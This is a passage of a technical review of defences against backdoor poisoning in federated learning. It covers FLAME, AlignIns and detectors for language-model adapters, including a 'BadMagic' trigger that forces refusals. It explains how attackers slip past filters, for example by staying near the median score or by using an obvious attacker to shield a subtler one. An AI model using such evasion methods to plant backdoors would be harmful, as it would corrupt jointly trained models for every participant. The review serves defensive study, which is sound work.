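With non-IID data, the pardon raised accuracy from 86.7% to 87.7% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), from 89.3% to 90.4% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and from 74.4% to 76.2% on CIFAR-10. The ASR fell on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but rose from 1.8% to 3.5% on FashionMNIST, so readmitting clients carried a small risk. Ding and colleagues did not report an FPR or say how many of the pardoned clients were honest.

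The gains were almost as large when all clients had similar data, at 0.6, 1.1 and 2.0 points. The benefit may therefore come mainly from averaging more updates, since a benefit from bringing back clients with unusual data would probably be much larger when data differ. The pardon is also least likely to help the most unusual clients, because it favours updates that resemble those already in the trusted group. The two honest digit-reading clients described earlier had bias updates 96 degrees apart. On that evidence, if the trusted group resembled one of them, the other would remain excluded.

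### Does exclusion matter if accuracy holds?

Losing honest updates may do little harm, because clients often have overlapping data and the server may accept a client in one round after rejecting it in another. On Reddit, FLAME rejected 39% of the honest clients, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

Dao and colleagues provide the best test of this reply, because they measured FPR in rounds without attackers and accuracy in training without attackers. They do not name the dataset beside the figures, which appear in an appendix on FEMNIST (handwriting divided by writer), but the accuracy of plain averaging is close to what they report for CIFAR-10.

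| Filter | FPR without attackers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.8% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 61.3% |

For CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues drew ten clients per round. FLAME could reject at most 40% of them, and it again rejected almost that many. With FEMNIST and 30 clients per round, the limit would be 46.7%.

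FLAME's accuracy was 2.2 points below that of plain averaging, but Multi-Krum, which rejected nobody, was within a tenth of a point of FLAME. The two-point gap is therefore too small to show how much the rejections reduced accuracy. DeepSight rejected a quarter of the honest clients and was still more accurate than RFLBAT, which rejected fewer than one in twelve. The reply is right to the extent that a filter can reject two fifths of honest clients without an obvious fall in accuracy. Even BackdoorIndicator, which rejected nearly everyone in this test, was still 61.3% accurate. Its false positive rate here is also far above any that Li and Dai reported for it, so the low error rates that inventors report for their own detectors should be treated with caution.

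Ding and colleagues found larger accuracy losses with FLAME when attackers were present. At a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5, its accuracy was lower than that of plain averaging by 0.1 points on MNIST, 3.0 on FashionMNIST, 4.3 on SVHN and 5.0 on CIFAR-10. With evenly distributed data, the loss on CIFAR-10 was between 1.3 and 3.0 points, depending on the attack. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, so these figures overstate the accuracy lost to its rejections alone. Li and Dai, who measured the FPR most thoroughly, compare accuracy only between their own method and no defence.

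The reply also leaves out the effect on security. Each honest update that FLAME rejects gives the remaining attackers more weight. Dao and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of all clients under the attacker's control. In four of them, only 2.6% to 4.1% of the clients that FLAME rejected were attackers, compared with about 10% if it had rejected clients at random. With a fixed trigger, the attack success rate was 84.2% with FLAME and 58.2% with plain averaging. FLAME also raised the rate in three of the other attacks, and the rate was 100% with either method in the last. FLAME did better on FEMNIST, where it caught 63% to 79% of poisoned updates in three of the five attacks, but at least 84% of the clients it rejected were still honest. Dao and colleagues do not propose a defence, though three of them helped to invent IBA, the attack with the 100% success rate.

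### What an average hides

Average accuracy can also hide heavy losses for clients with unusual data. In *DoBlock* (2026), Tan, Li and colleagues studied clients whose data come from different domains, where the classes are the same but look different. One of their datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They gave each of the four domains to five of 20 clients, two of them attackers, and also divided the data unevenly with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.5. All 20 clients took part in each of the 200 rounds, and the attack ran during the last 100.

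| Test images | Accuracy with plain averaging | Accuracy with FLAME | Accuracy with AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90.6% | 99.7% | 90.8% |
| Paintings | 75.8% | 89.5% | 58.6% |
| Cartoons | 87.7% | 82.7% | 46.2% |
| Sketches | 88.9% | 41.7% | 56.0% |
| Average | 85.8% | 78.4% | 62.9% |

With FLAME, average accuracy fell by about 7 points. Accuracy on sketches fell by 47 points, while accuracy on photographs and paintings rose. An operator who saw only the average would not know that the model had become nearly useless to the clients with sketches. FLAME also gave no protection against the attack, since the ASR was 100% with or without it. AlignIns reduced the ASR to 42%, but accuracy fell sharply in every domain except photographs.

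Tan and colleagues do not report FPRs in these comparisons, so the evidence that FLAME rejected honest clients is indirect. It is plausible, though, because FLAME can reject up to nine of 20 clients in a round and so could reject all five that have sketches. Multi-Krum, which also keeps the models closest to one another, showed a similar pattern, with 97.4% accuracy on photographs and 52.6% on sketches. Tan and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the figures probably come from a single run.

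It can be hard to predict which clients will lose accuracy under FLAME. On a second dataset of four digit collections, FLAME reduced accuracy on MNIST's plain handwritten digits from 97.8% to 78.6%, although these are usually the easiest to read. FLAME did much better on PACS when the attackers divided the trigger among themselves. The attack success rate fell to 7%, and average accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 87.6% for plain averaging.

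Tan and colleagues were promoting DoBlock. One of them, Songze Li, also co-wrote BackdoorIndicator, so the two papers are not fully independent. In DoBlock, each client keeps its classifier to itself and shares only a small module that adjusts the style of images, so the server does not filter clients or need to decide which are honest. But the server also no longer trains one complete model for everybody, which makes DoBlock's higher accuracy hard to compare with FLAME's.

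## AlignIns: comparing the direction and signs of updates

Xu and colleagues presented AlignIns at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. The server gives each update two scores, one for its overall direction and one for the signs of its largest parameters, and rejects any client with either score too far from the round's median. Under FLAME, by contrast, the server looks for models that lie close to one another. With AlignIns, two honest updates can point in quite different directions and both pass, provided their scores are similar.

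Xu and colleagues judge updates by direction because attackers can easily give theirs an ordinary length, and because all updates become short towards the end of training. They avoid comparing clients in pairs, since honest updates differ widely when data are non-IID. Their method doesn't require the number of attackers as an input. The server keeps no record of past behaviour, because they assume that updates arrive anonymously.

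### Two scores for each update

The first score is called temporal direction alignment (TDA). It is the cosine similarity between client $i$'s update and the current global model:

$$\mathrm{TDA}_i = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, w_t\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|w_t\|}$$

The abstract describes TDA as alignment with the overall update direction, but the formula uses the model's parameters, not the direction in which the model has been moving. According to Xu and colleagues, attackers' updates have similar TDA values, which differ from those of honest clients, because attackers have to learn a backdoor as well as the main task. However, TDA reduces a direction in a space with millions of dimensions to one number, so two updates at right angles to each other can have the same TDA. Honest updates can therefore vary and still have similar scores, but a poisoned update can also have a TDA typical of honest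 ones.

The second score, masked principal sign alignment (MPSA), looks at individual parameters. The server first takes a vote. For each parameter, every client's update counts as +1 if it increases the parameter and −1 if it decreases it, and the sign of the total is the majority sign:

$$p = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_i)\Big)$$

The server then takes the $k$ parameters that client $i$ changed most and calculates the share whose sign agrees with the majority:

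$$\mathrm{MPSA}_i = 1 - \frac{\big\|(\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_i) - p)\odot \mathrm{Top}_k(\Delta_i)\big\|_0}{k}$$

$\mathrm{Top}_k$ is 1 for the client's $k$ largest changes and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries, which here are the disagreements. By default, $k$ is 30% of all parameters. Xu and colleagues leave out the rest because a large network has many unimportant parameters whose signs would outweigh those of the important ones.

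Suppose the digit-reading example from earlier has 20 honest clients, two for each digit, and four fifths of each client's images show its own digit. In the first step, each client raises the bias for its own digit by 0.70 and lowers the other nine by about 0.08. Eighteen of the 20 clients lower any given bias, so the majority sign is negative for all ten. Of each client's three largest changes, the one for its own digit has the opposite sign to the majority and the other two match it. All 20 clients therefore have an MPSA of 2/3, even though their updates point in ten different directions.

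The attacker holds equal numbers of every digit and relabels its 7s as 1s. Its bias for the 1 rises, its bias for the 7 falls, and the rest don't move. Only the sign for the 7 matches the majority, so the attacker stands out with an MPSA of 1/3. An honest client with perfectly balanced data would stand out even more, with an MPSA of 0, because none of its biases would move and so none of its signs would match. In practice its biases would drift a little at random, giving it an MPSA of about 1/2, which is still lower than the other honest clients' scores.

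### Distance from the median

The server converts both scores into a median-based Z-score. If $x_i$ is client $i$'s TDA or MPSA, then

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{med}(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the round's scores. Each score has a filtering radius, 1.0 by default, and the server keeps a client only if both of its Z-scores lie between minus the radius and plus the radius. It then finds the median length $c$ of the updates it has kept, shortens any that are longer, and averages them with equal weights:

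$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\,\min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of clients that passed. Unlike FLAME, AlignIns leaves rejected clients out of this median, so that honest updates are more likely to determine it. The whole procedure added 0.13 seconds per round in the paper's tests.

| Step | What the server computes for a client | What it takes from the round's other clients |
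|---|---|---|
| TDA | Cosine of the update with the global model | Nothing |
| MPSA | Share of its largest changes that agree with the majority | The majority sign of every parameter |
| Z-scores | Distance from the median, in standard deviations | The median and the spread of both scores |
| Clipping | Factor by which to shorten the update | The median length of the kept updates |

AlignIns computes all of these references from the updates the server sees, so they are only as reliable as that set of updates. The available set of updates also matters when AlignIns runs without a server.

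The test is two-sided, so the server can reject an honest client for matching the majority unusually closely as well as for differing from it. Xu and colleagues tried an attack in which malicious clients gave every parameter the majority sign. This gave them the maximum MPSA of 1.0, far above everyone else's, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was only 1.8%. In another attack, each malicious client copied the signs of a randomly chosen honest update, and the ASR was 2.3%. Neither attack aimed for the median score, the obvious target for an attacker who knew the rule.

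### What a radius of 1 does to honest clients

If all five clients are honest and have TDA values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, the median is 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.014. The first and last clients are 0.02 from the median, or about 1.4 standard deviations, so a radius of 1 rejects both. The MPSA check could then reject more.

The server would reject the same two clients even if all the clients were more alike. With values from 0.038 to 0.042 in equal steps, the standard deviation is ten times smaller, but the rejections don't change. The Z-score measures how far out each client is relative to the others, and some client is always furthest out, even when the differences are small.

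With a radius of 1, the server has to reject at least one client in nearly every round. The standard deviation is the root-mean-square distance from the mean, and the root-mean-square distance from the median is never smaller, so the scores cannot all be less than one standard deviation from the median. The exceptions are rounds in which all scores are the same or fall into two tightly packed groups of equal size.

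If honest clients' scores are normally distributed, about 68.3% of them lie within one standard deviation of the median and pass each check. If the two scores are also independent, about 46.6% (0.683²) of honest clients pass both checks, so the server rejects roughly 53% of them. This share stays about the same however many clients there are, because a larger group has the same spread. FLAME always keeps more than half of the round's clients, but AlignIns has no such minimum.

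The scores are probably not independent. An honest client with unusual data may well have unusual TDA and MPSA scores, in which case the two checks reject some of the same clients. If they rejected exactly the same ones, the loss would be 32%. Xu and colleagues do not report how many honest clients AlignIns rejected, so the estimate cannot be checked against their paper.

An attacker's presence can reduce the number of honest clients that the server rejects. Suppose a sixth client, an attacker with a TDA of −0.10, joins the first five. The median moves to 0.035 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.054. The attacker is then 2.5 standard deviations from the median, while every honest client is within half a standard deviation, so the server rejects only the attacker. The server is therefore most accurate when an attack is obvious, and it rejects the most honest clients when there is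 no attack.

An obvious attacker can also keep a subtler one from being rejected. If a client with a TDA of 0.00 joined the five honest clients, it would be 1.8 standard deviations from the median and the server would reject it. If the attacker at −0.10 were also present, that distance would fall to 0.6 standard deviations and the client at 0.00 would pass this check. This happens because a single extreme value can inflate the standard deviation. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes a rival defence, FedMAST, which uses the median absolute deviation for most of its scores. This is the median of the distances from the median, and one extreme client barely changes it.

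### What wider radii let through

Widening the radii is the simplest way to keep more honest clients. Under the same assumptions of normal, independent scores and no attackers, radii of 1.5 would reject 25% of honest clients, radii of 2 would reject 9%, and radii of 3 would reject 0.5%.

Xu and colleagues tested several radii on non-IID data. The attackers used either Badnet, which relies on a fixed trigger, or PGD, which keeps the poisoned model close to the global one. The third column below gives the estimate described above, and the others show the measured ASR.

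| MPSA radius | TDA radius | Honest clients rejected (estimate) | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, fixed trigger | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 74% | 4.7% | 63.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 74% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 53% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 9% | 57.5% | 81.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

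On CIFAR-10, radii wide enough to accept most honest clients also let the backdoor in, so rejecting honest clients seems to be part of how AlignIns works there, as it may be for FLAME. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes, radii of 2 were safe against both attacks. With the fixed trigger, the model classified 47.1% of the triggered images correctly, up from 44.7% with the default radii, which suggests that the defaults were discarding useful updates. Under PGD, that share fell from 48.4% to 47.0%. An operator would not know in advance which of the two datasets their task resembled.

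Stricter filtering can also increase the ASR. On CIFAR-10, reducing the TDA radius from 1.0 to 0.5 while keeping the MPSA radius at 1.0 raised the ASR under PGD from 2.3% to 63.6%. A plausible reason is that the attackers' TDA values were close to the median, so the tighter radius removed honest clients and gave the attackers a larger share of the average. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this result, but they acknowledge that an overly strict radius may discard honest updates.

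### Results on even and uneven data

The main experiments had 20 clients, four of them attackers, and all 20 took part in every round. Both radii were 1.0. For non-IID data, the Dirichlet concentration was 0.5. The attackers poisoned 30% or 50% of their images. They used a fixed trigger, a trigger divided among them, or Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that other clients hardly change. Xu and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter, which removes every attacker and no honest client.

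| Data | Clean accuracy, plain averaging | Clean accuracy, AlignIns | ASR, plain averaging | ASR, AlignIns | Triggered images classified correctly, perfect filter | Triggered images classified correctly, AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 89.5% | 88.6% | 61.7% | 2.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 85.1% | 83.8% | 60.2% | 1.9% | 83.1% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 64.3% | 63.5% | 97.5% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
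| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 63.3% | 59.2% | 98.9% | 0.7% | 50.2% | 47.2% |

The clean accuracies come from training without an attack, and the other figures are averages over six attacks. For non-IID data, the averages printed in the paper differ slightly from those calculated from its individual results, so the table uses the recalculated averages.

AlignIns stopped the backdoor almost completely in all four settings. Xu and colleagues got similar results when the server drew 20 of 100 clients per round, with an ASR of 0.9% on IID data and 1.9% on non-IID data. Accuracy on triggered images fell only slightly as the share of attackers rose from 5% to 30%. The hardest attack they tried optimised the trigger. At a concentration of 0.3, its ASR was 5.2% with AlignIns and 94.0% with plain averaging.

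AlignIns lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points on both datasets with IID data, but by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100 with non-IID data. We would expect this difference if AlignIns rejects many honest clients, because the remaining clients can make up for the rejected ones only if their data are similar. Clipping may also account for some of the loss. Tan and colleagues' results for cartoons and sketches fit the same pattern.

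On MNIST and FashionMNIST, AlignIns matched the perfect filter, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it identifies malicious updates accurately while preserving honest ones. The claim about malicious updates is well supported, but confirming that honest updates are preserved requires a count of rejected clients, which can't be inferred from the finished model's scores.

Xu and colleagues' test of the separate components suggests that the filter also misses attackers when data are non-IID. With a fixed trigger on non-IID CIFAR-10, the ASR was 94.1% with the MPSA check alone, 77.6% with the TDA check alone and 47.0% with both. It fell to 1.7% only when the server also clipped the updates. With IID data, the ASR was 2.0% with the two checks and no clipping. Xu and colleagues credit clipping partly with improving detection, but shortening an update changes neither its direction nor its signs,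 so clipping cannot affect who passes the filter in the same round. It could help detection only in later rounds, by keeping the global model cleaner. As with FLAME, the low ASR after clipping is therefore not evidence that the filter separated attackers from honest clients.

### What the robustness theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the server's result can be from the average of all honest updates. If $m$ of the $n$ clients are attackers, the squared distance between the two is at most

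$$\kappa = \left(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\right)\left(\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+1\right)(2\bar\nu+\bar\zeta)+8c^2\right)$$

Here $\bar\nu$ is the random variation in honest clients' gradients, $\bar\zeta$ is a limit on how much those gradients differ because of non-IID data, and $c$ is the clipping length. The guarantee weakens as honest clients' data differ more. The theorem requires $m < n/(3+\epsilon)$, where the positive number $\epsilon$ describes how far the attackers are from making up a third of the clients. It also requires a small learning rate and radii wide enough for the server to keep at least $n - 2m$ updates.

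This last condition is hard to reconcile with the default radii. With no attackers, the server must keep all $n$ updates, but with a radius of 1 it nearly always rejects at least one. With 20 clients, four of them attackers, it must keep at least 12 updates. If it rejects all four attackers, it can reject at most four of the 16 honest clients (25%), well below the 53% estimated above. Xu and colleagues warn that radii that are too small leave too few updates to average, but they do not report whether their experiments met the condition.

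The learning rate must be at most 1/(2τ), where τ is the number of training steps a client takes per round. The experiments started at a rate of 0.1, which allows at most five steps. Each client went through about 2,500 images twice, so it would have needed batches of about 1,000 images to finish in five steps.

The proof also doesn't use the cosine or the signs, only the number of updates kept, the number of attackers and the clipping. A server that picked $n - 2m$ updates at random and clipped them would have the same guarantee. The theorem is therefore mainly about clipping and averaging, and the case for TDA and MPSA depends on the experiments.

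A second theorem bounds how far the final model can drift from one trained only on honest clients. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the sum of the squared server learning rates. If the rate stayed at its initial value of 1 for all 150 rounds on CIFAR-10, this factor would exceed 2¹⁵⁰, making the bound too large to be useful in practice.

### Tests by other teams

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FedSurrogate* that AlignIns remains sensitive to ordinary variation among honest clients, and that filters based on alignment are weak against Neurotoxin because the attack leaves an update's overall direction intact. Xu and colleagues' results do not support the second criticism, since the ASR under Neurotoxin never exceeded 2.7%.

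*FedSurrogate* also makes what seems a stronger argument, that scoring the whole update at once dilutes the evidence of a backdoor. Backdoors tend to sit in a few layers of a network, and the score also covers millions of clean parameters. Subramanian and colleagues report a supporting result from an attack they built, which concentrates on the layers most important to the backdoor and softens the changes there. Over 200 rounds, the ASR was 100% with plain averaging, 99.5% with AlignIns, 32.8% with FLAME and 1.5% with FedMAST, which scores individual layers as well as the whole update. AlignIns failed even though the attack was designed to evade FedMAST. However, the same team built both the attack and FedMAST, and a different attacker might do better against FedMAST.

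The broadest comparison comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*. Their own method, FedDAB, uses the same kind of sign check, median-based Z-score, default radii and clipping as AlignIns, but replaces TDA with an update's average cosine similarity to all the others. It also stores each participant's signs from the last three rounds and changes local training so that honest updates become more alike.

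Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on three datasets with 20 participants, of whom 30%, 40% or 50% were attackers. With 30% or 40%, the attack success rate (ASR) with AlignIns was never above 4.6%. With 50%, it was below 9% in 11 of the 12 tests. The exception was the fixed trigger on CIFAR-100, where the model classified none of the triggered images correctly and the reported average for the dataset implies an ASR of 100%.

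When half of the participants are attackers, the median can lie anywhere between the two groups, so it is surprising that AlignIns did so well in the other 11 tests, which went far beyond what its theorem covers. But Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison only at a Dirichlet concentration of 1.0, where data are more even than in Xu and colleagues' non-IID tests. They tested only FedDAB on less even splits. They also report no false-positive rates, so the comparison shows how well AlignIns resists attacks but not how often it rejects honest participants.

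An appendix to *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) does report what happened to the honest clients. Ten clients, one of them an attacker, trained GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia text. AlignIns caught the attacker and rejected none of the nine honest clients.

This good result is consistent with the arithmetic above. If nine honest clients have nearly the same score and the attacker's is far away, the standard deviation is about 0.3 times the distance between them. With a radius of 1, the server keeps every honest client within that range and rejects only the attacker. But Al Mamun and colleagues report only a yes or no for each defence, without counts per round, and the appendix includes no test without an attacker. If the nine honest clients had trained alone with the default radii, the server would almost certainly have rejected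 at least one of them.

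## AlignIns on a network of nodes that fine-tune a language model

In September 2026, a team introduced CHORUS, a detector for nodes that jointly fine-tune a language model without a server, and ran AlignIns on the same network for comparison. AlignIns rejected more than a third of the models that honest nodes sent. Xu and colleagues had not counted how many honest clients AlignIns rejects.

### Sixteen nodes and one attacker

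Fine-tuning means training an existing language model a little further, for example on a company's own questions and answers. A model with seven billion parameters is too large to send to every neighbour in every round, so the nodes use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the model's original weights and adds small trainable matrices to each layer. If $W_0$ is one of the original weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

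$$W = W_0 + sBA$$

where $s$ is a fixed number, $B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide. In the experiment, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million parameters, but its $B$ and $A$ have only 65,536 between them. All these small matrices together form an adapter of about 80 megabytes, and the nodes exchange nothing else of the model.

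The network has 16 nodes with three neighbours each (a 3-regular graph). The nodes fine-tune an openly available model, either Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B, on instructions with sample answers from Alpaca or Dolly-15k. The team divided the instructions by type of task with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1, which makes the split very uneven. But each node drew its examples independently, so an example in Dolly-15k went to two nodes on average. The team notes that this overlap makes honest nodes more alike than a concentration of 0.1 would otherwise make them, which should help AlignIns.

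In each of 24 rounds, a node trains its adapter, sends it to its neighbours, and averages it with the adapters it accepts from them. The single attacker inserts the word "BadMagic" into 600 of its instructions and replaces their answers with a fixed refusal. It ignores the adapters it receives, because merging them would dilute the backdoor. The ASR here is the share of trigger-containing instructions that a model refuses to answer. Without a defence, it averaged between 48% and 63% among the attacker's three neighbours, although they had never trained on a poisoned example.

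### Fitting AlignIns to a neighbourhood

AlignIns scores each update on its overall direction (TDA) and on the signs of its largest parameters (MPSA). A node has no global model and sees only its neighbours' adapters, so the team had to replace most of what AlignIns uses to calculate these scores.

| Part of AlignIns | On a server | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | The change a client made in this round | The neighbour's whole adapter, $sBA$ |
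| Reference for TDA | The global model | The node's own adapter |
| Majority sign for MPSA | All updates in the round | Four adapters: the node's own and three received |
| Median and standard deviation | All clients' scores | The scores of the three received adapters |
| Both filtering radii | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clipping of long updates | Yes | No |

The team compared the product $BA$ because different pairs of factors can give the same product. If a node reversed the sign of every number in both $B$ and $A$, its model would stay the same, but all the signs would disagree in a check on the factors.

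The product contains everything the adapter has learned since the start, including what it learned from neighbours. Xu and colleagues chose single-round updates to capture each client's latest adjustments. The adapted version instead examines this accumulated learning, and its TDA score measures how closely a neighbour resembles the node itself.

### Who AlignIns rejected

The team counted one decision for each adapter that an honest node received. Each round had 45 decisions, 42 about honest adapters and three about the attacker's. The table gives averages over three runs, with the ASR measured on the attacker's neighbours.

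| Model and data | FPR | TPR | ASR without defence | ASR with AlignIns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 37.3% | 75.0% | 48.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2, Dolly-15k | 34.3% | 92.1% | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 35.0% | 96.8% | 62.6% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3, Dolly-15k | 35.7% | 96.3% | 60.0% | 0.2% |

AlignIns missed a quarter of the attacker's adapters in the first setting but largely stopped the backdoor in the other three. The ASR of 23.0% comes mainly from a single run, which ended with one honest node refusing every test instruction that contained the trigger. In the other two runs, no honest node ended with an ASR above 5%. The backdoor also spread least in the bad run when there was no defence. The team suggests that the attacker's adapter may have stayed close to the honest ones, much like the mild attacks that got past FLAME.

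Rejecting so many honest adapters did little harm on average. Cross-entropy loss on unseen examples, which is lower when a model gives the correct tokens a higher probability, was between 0.008 and 0.024 higher with AlignIns than with a perfect filter. The model therefore gave each correct token roughly 1% to 2% less probability. AlignIns still had the worst result in all four settings, behind every other method and no defence. As with FLAME and AlignIns on a server, an average cannot show whether nodes with unusual tasks lost more.

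### The radius and the size of the neighbourhood

With a radius of 1.0, AlignIns would have had an FPR of at least about 29% in this network, even if it had caught the attacker every time. As on a server, this radius nearly always excludes the participant furthest from the median. With three neighbours, the only exception is when all their scores are identical.

The attacker has three neighbours, so the other 12 honest nodes receive only honest adapters. Each of them has to reject at least one adapter per round, which makes at least 12 of the 42 honest adapters received, or 28.6%. The measured rates correspond to 14 to 16 rejected honest adapters per round, so the rule itself accounts for most of the rejections.

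The estimated FPR for a large group of honest clients was 53%, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and that the two checks are independent. For three adapters, the same assumptions give 64%, or 56% if the software divides by $n-1$ when it calculates the standard deviation. A small neighbourhood therefore raises the expected FPR somewhat, but most of the FPR comes from the radius.

On Llama-2 and Alpaca, nodes rejected nearly 60% of all adapters in the first round, close to the estimates for independent checks. The share later settled at around 34%, or about one neighbour in three, as would happen if both checks usually rejected the same neighbour.

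To test whether a larger population would help, the team saved the adapters from a run without a defence and applied AlignIns to them afterwards. They computed MPSA over the neighbourhood, all nodes within two steps, and the whole network.

| Adapters used for MPSA | FPR, round 1 | Attacker's adapters caught, round 1 | FPR, rounds 5, 13 and 24 | Attacker's adapters caught, rounds 5, 13 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
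| 4 | 57.1% | 3 of 3 | 45–55% | 1 of 3 |
| About 10 | 59.5% | 3 of 3 | 45–67% | 1 of 3 |
| 16 | 47.6% | 3 of 3 | 62–67% | 3 of 3 |

The team concludes that the high FPR does not depend on population size. The evidence is limited, because each first-round figure comes from 42 decisions, so the difference between 57.1% and 59.5% is a single adapter. The replay also enlarged the population only for MPSA. If the TDA check still used three adapters, it alone would have rejected at least one each time. But the estimates above support the same conclusion.

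The population did affect how many of the attacker's adapters AlignIns caught. In later rounds it caught all three only when MPSA covered the whole network, which no node can observe. By then the backdoor had been spreading for several rounds as the attacker's neighbours merged its adapter, so their adapters had probably become more similar to it. The replay is therefore a harder test than the live runs, in which AlignIns rejected some of the attacker's adapters from the start.

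The network also raises the FPR because an attacker's score affects fewer comparisons. On a server, an obvious attacker's score brings honest clients within the radius for the whole round. In the network, only the attacker's three neighbours include its score in their comparisons. The other 12 honest nodes compare only honest adapters, without the attacker's score to bring them within the radius.

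### Whether the comparison was fair

The main objection is that the team kept the default radii, which were a poor choice for this network. Xu and colleagues chose 1.0 for rounds of 20 clients and described the radii as a way to trade security against accuracy. With three scores, the furthest is always between about 1.2 and 2.1 standard deviations from the median. Any radius below that range, including the default, makes every node reject someone in every round, while any radius above it rejects nobody.

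A radius of 2.0 would reject about 11% of honest adapters under the assumptions used above, or none with the other formula for the standard deviation. It might also accept the attacker's update, as it did in Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. We would need to test several radii on this network to know how well a retuned AlignIns would work.

The team put more work into tuning their own method, CHORUS. They set several of its parameters by replaying its decisions on adapters saved from one run, and they placed one of its two main thresholds in a gap they had observed in their experiments.

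Leaving out clipping also put AlignIns at a disadvantage, because in Xu and colleagues' test on uneven data, AlignIns stopped the backdoor only with clipping. The omission affects the ASR much more than the FPR, since clipping comes after the filter. The attacker also supplied a third of the adapters that each of its neighbours received, which is just outside the range that Xu and colleagues' robustness theorem covers.

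Besides the overlap in training data, the experiment favoured AlignIns because the attacker ignored its neighbours' adapters, which made its own easier to tell apart. The team also tried an attacker that merges adapters like an honest node, but only against CHORUS. They expected AlignIns to do worse against this attacker.

The FPR of 34% to 37% is therefore a reasonable measurement of what an operator would get by running AlignIns with its published settings on a sparse network, but it is weaker evidence of the best AlignIns could achieve there.

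### How CHORUS examines an adapter

AlignIns looks only at an adapter's numbers. CHORUS loads the adapter into the language model and examines the text it produces, using two tests.

The first test relies on a finding from *ICLScan*, a method for checking a single language model, that a model with a backdoor learns a new trigger unusually easily from examples in its prompt. Each node picks a random dictionary word as its own test trigger. It builds a prompt from three of its private examples, adds the word to one of the instructions, and replaces that instruction's answer with a refusal. The prompt ends with a new instruction that contains the same word. The node tries 30 such prompts and flags the adapter if the model refuses more than a quarter of them.

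The nodes that received the same adapter then share their results and reject it only if more than half flagged it. No node needs to know the attacker's real trigger. In a small test with evenly divided data, a backdoored adapter refused 60% of prompts even when the test word was "the", while a clean one refused 6.7%.

This test weakens as training continues. The attacker's average refusal rate fell from 93.3% in round 3 to 46.7% in round 24, probably because a model that has thoroughly memorised one trigger responds less to new examples. The second test checks for the memorised refusal.

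For this, a node prompts the received adapter without showing it any refusal, and collects phrases that recur in its answers over several rounds. The receivers pool these phrases, and each receiver tests the most promising ones for itself. For a phrase $y$ and an adapter $\theta$, it calculates

$$M_\theta(y) = \text{average of } \big[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{prompt showing } y) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{prompt without } y)\big]$$

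where $\ell_\theta$ is the average log-probability per token of the phrase. The team calls $M$ "movability". If a model has never learned the phrase, seeing it in the prompt makes it much more likely. If the model has memorised the phrase, it was already likely and the prompt changes little. The node divides the sender's movability by its own and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase:

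$$\frac{M_{\text{sender}}(y)}{M_{\text{receiver}}(y)} < 0.1$$

In one case, the phrase was a refusal beginning "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant". Showing the phrase raised its log-probability under the receivers' adapters by about 1.07 per token, which nearly triples the probability, but lowered it by 0.08 under the attacker's. The ratio of the attacker's change to the receivers' was −0.07, so the receivers rejected the attacker's adapter. Every fine-tuned assistant has memorised stock phrases such as "Here is the", so a node ignores phrases whose probability hardly changes under its own adapter either.

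A node also records its verdicts on each neighbour. It stops merging a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row, and after further rejections it tests that neighbour only once every ten rounds. ARGUS, the same group's earlier detector from *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), keeps a similar record of trust.

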